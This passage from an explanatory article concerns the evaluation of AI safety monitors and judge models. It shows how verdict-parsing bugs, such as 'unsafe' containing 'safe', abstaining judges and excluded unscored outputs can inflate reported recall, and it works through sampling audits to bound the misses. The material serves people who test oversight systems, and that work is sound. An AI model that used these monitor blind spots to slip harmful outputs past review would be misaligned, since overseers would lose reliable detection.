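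Software can also misread a clear verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first run of an experiment showed a small model answering every trivia question correctly. The program that read the judge's verdicts looked for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed the mistake because 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones was an impossible result for such a small model. An oversight system could make the same mistake, since "unsafe" contains "safe", but the error might be harder to notice because a long run without any harmful outputs might look normal.

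Most evaluations exclude unusable verdicts, and some check whether this is reasonable. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in AI judges, found that for every judge, fewer than 3% of scores were unreadable, and that each type of failure was about equally common in the original and altered inputs. This is good evidence that the exclusions didn't distort the study's comparison, but it would be weaker evidence for a company looking for rare harms. In the opening case, only 1% of outputs are harmful, so an excluded 3% could contain all of them.

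*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) explicitly lets its judges answer "N/A" when they can't evaluate a response. It excludes those items from the scores but reports their share, which exceeded 50% for some kinds of deliberately altered input. This suggests that judges can sometimes recognise an item they shouldn't score, although *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes it as still unclear whether an automated judge can recognise when it lacks a sufficient basis for a verdict.

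Reporting the share of missing verdicts helps, but it doesn't show how much they affect recall. A company can show this by calculating recall twice, first counting every harmful output without a verdict as missed and then as caught. In the opening case, this gives 38% and 98%, so the 95% depends almost entirely on how the unscored outputs are counted.

### Auditing the abstentions

That calculation requires knowing how many of the unscored outputs are harmful. Reviewers can estimate this most directly by labeling a random sample. If they checked 300 of the 1,000 in the opening case, they would find about 18 harmful ones. The company would then estimate that there are 60 in total, with a 95% range of about 37 to 83. If it releases unscored outputs, its recall is between about 31% and 49%, which is imprecise but more than enough to reject the reported 95%.

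An audit that finds nothing is less reassuring than it may seem. If a share *p* of the unscored outputs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is about $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%. With 95% confidence, the company can therefore conclude only that the rate is no higher than about 1%, or 10 in 1,000. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size. If the company cares only about this particular batch of 1,000, the exact limit is 8, because the reviewers have already cleared 300 of them.)

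If even 10 of the 1,000 unscored outputs were harmful, the whole stream would contain 50 harmful outputs, and a company that released the unscored ones would have a recall of 76%. To show that at most one of the 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to check 777 of them and find no harmful ones.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful output they see. If they recognise only half, the rate of harmful outputs could be as high as about 2%, or 20 in 1,000, even after a clean audit of 300, and recall could be as low as 63%.

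The almost 9,000 outputs that the classifier scored as harmless need an audit too, because the 95% assumes the company knows that only two of them are harmful. Even if a random sample of 300 contained no harmful outputs, there could still be about 90 misses among the rest. The classifier would then have caught only 38 of the 128 harmful outputs it scored, or 30%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the unscored outputs as a whole. If a tenth of them are code, a sample of 300 contains about 30 code outputs, and if none of those is harmful, the limit for code is still almost 10%. To get the 1% limit separately for code, chemistry and letters in a continuing stream, reviewers would need to check about 300 unscored outputs of each kind.
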